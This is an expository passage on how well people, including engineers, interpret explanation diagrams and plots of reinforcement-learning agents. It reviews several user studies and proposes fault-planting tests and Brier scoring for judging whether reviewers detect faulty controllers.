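A small study suggests that experienced players can predict an agent's behaviour well with the right diagram. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) recruited eight people with more than seven years' experience of real-time strategy games. Participants saw a moment from a simpler game of this type and were asked what would happen a few steps later. In one condition, they had a diagram whose arrows showed, for example, that having more barracks leads to more long-range units. In the other, they could see how much each feature contributed and look back at earlier moments.

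All eight answers were correct with the diagram, compared with four of eight without it. If each person answered one question in each condition, as the totals suggest, only four people's results differed. All four did better with the diagram, but chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues fairly call the study exploratory. They also report average trust ratings above 4 out of 5, but the results from Ms. Pacman give little reason to treat such ratings as evidence of understanding. One player mistook a trade-off between two types of unit for a contradiction until the experimenter explained it.

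People can also predict an action correctly without understanding the strategy. In *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), 50 people worked out which action a decision tree would choose in Ms. Pacman. The tree was a surrogate for a trained network, and its branches tested the values of unnamed features that the network had extracted from the screen, such as whether feature 13 was above 0.81. Anyone who can compare two numbers can follow these branches to the correct action, but the branches do not mention ghosts or dots. Even a perfect score would show only that the tree is easy to follow, not that a reader could judge whether the strategy was sensible.

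A wrong prediction is just as ambiguous, because it can show where a controller departs from human strategy but not whether the controller or the person is wrong. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which people using explanations to predict an agent's actions sometimes did worse than guessing, because the agent could succeed in unintuitive ways.

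### How closely the readers resembled engineers

Few of these participants resembled the engineers who would examine a learned controller at work.

| Study | Readers | Task | Resemblance to engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers and colleagues | 100 people recruited online | Name the goal | Slight |
| Huber and colleagues | 134 people recruited online, 14 of whom did AI research | Name important objects and pick the better agent | Slight for most |
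| Greydanus and colleagues | 31 university students | Find which agent had a fault | Slight |
| Takagi and colleagues | Nine people with a computer science background | Match recordings | Some technical knowledge, but no expertise in reinforcement learning |
| Khanna and colleagues | People who knew strategy games | Find bugs | Knew the task |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight experienced players | Predict what happens next | Knew the task |

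The participants in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024), 15 people who worked on deep reinforcement learning systems, come closest. They looked for five planted faults, but debugging a program is a different skill from judging a drawn strategy.

Engineers might read the pictures better than the people recruited online. In Huber and colleagues' pilot tests, people who knew about reinforcement learning or deep learning found saliency maps easier to interpret. But engineers who built a controller may expect it to be sensible, much as the Ms. Pacman participants seemed to expect agents to stay alive. The type of picture matters too, and none of these studies used a plotted racing line or a map of target regions. A path on a track is more familiar than a saliency map, so it may be easier to read correctly, but this would need testing.

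### Testing the readers

An examiner can measure how well a team reads its own pictures by adding pictures of controllers with known faults. Suppose five engineers have to judge a model car's policy from plots of its path and speed. The examiner gives them plots of that policy and of several other controllers, some sound and some faulty, all under random labels. The plots should leave out lap times and crash counts, which could reveal the answer. Huber and colleagues covered the game score in their videos for this reason.

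The planted fault has to be subtle for the test to be worthwhile. Olson and colleagues wanted a flawed Space Invaders agent that scored about as well as a normal one. When they hid half the screen from the agent, it played only in the visible half, which people noticed easily. Hiding the barriers had no effect, because the agent learned where they were. Finally, they hid the agent's own ship. The resulting agent scored about as well as a normal one, and people could not identify its fault by watching it play.

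The examiner could also use a fault that appears only under certain conditions. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a simulated car drives normally until a trigger, such as being in a particular lane above another car, makes it switch to a second policy. Participants have to find the trigger. For the model car, the controller could be made to turn in too early only when a left-hand hairpin follows a long straight.

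The engineers should write down what they expect in each type of bend before they see the plots, as in the after-action review. They then give each controller a probability of being faulty. A useful measure of these probabilities is the *Brier score*,

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the reader's probability that controller $i$ is faulty, and $o_i$ is 1 if it is faulty and 0 if it is sound. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Someone who is always 90 percent sure but right only 60 percent of the time scores 0.33, so overconfidence can make a reader less useful than one who admits to having no idea.

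It is better to collect each engineer's answers before they discuss the plots, so that one confident person does not sway the rest. The benefit of several readers depends on how the examiner combines their answers. Suppose each reader detects 60 percent of faulty controllers and wrongly flags 20 percent of sound ones, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule for three readers | Faulty controllers flagged | Sound controllers flagged |
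|---|---|---|
| Flag if any reader objects | 94% | 49% |
| Flag if at least two object | 65% | 10% |

The first rule makes sense when a flag only leads to another simulated test, and the second when a flag stops a costly project. But readers who see the same misleading picture are likely to make the same mistake. With the saliency maps in Ms. Pacman, the most popular answer about the goal was wrong every time.

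*Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) describes a way to score people's reports by measuring the share of abnormal decisions they find and the share of their reports that are mistaken. With both figures, someone can't score well by reporting everything. Readers may also find real faults that nobody planted, so other people review those reports. The researchers then change the reported decisions and measure whether the agent performs better. For the car, the examiner could replace the suspicious turn-in point with the one the engineer recommends and run the same bend again.

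A single pair of controllers is not enough to judge a reader, because a guess would be right half the time. Even with ten pairs, someone guessing would get at least eight right about 5 percent of the time. To find out whether the plots help, the examiner can show a second group of engineers ordinary videos of the same controllers instead. If the group with the plots misses most of the planted faults, its approval of the real policy is weak evidence that the policy is sound.
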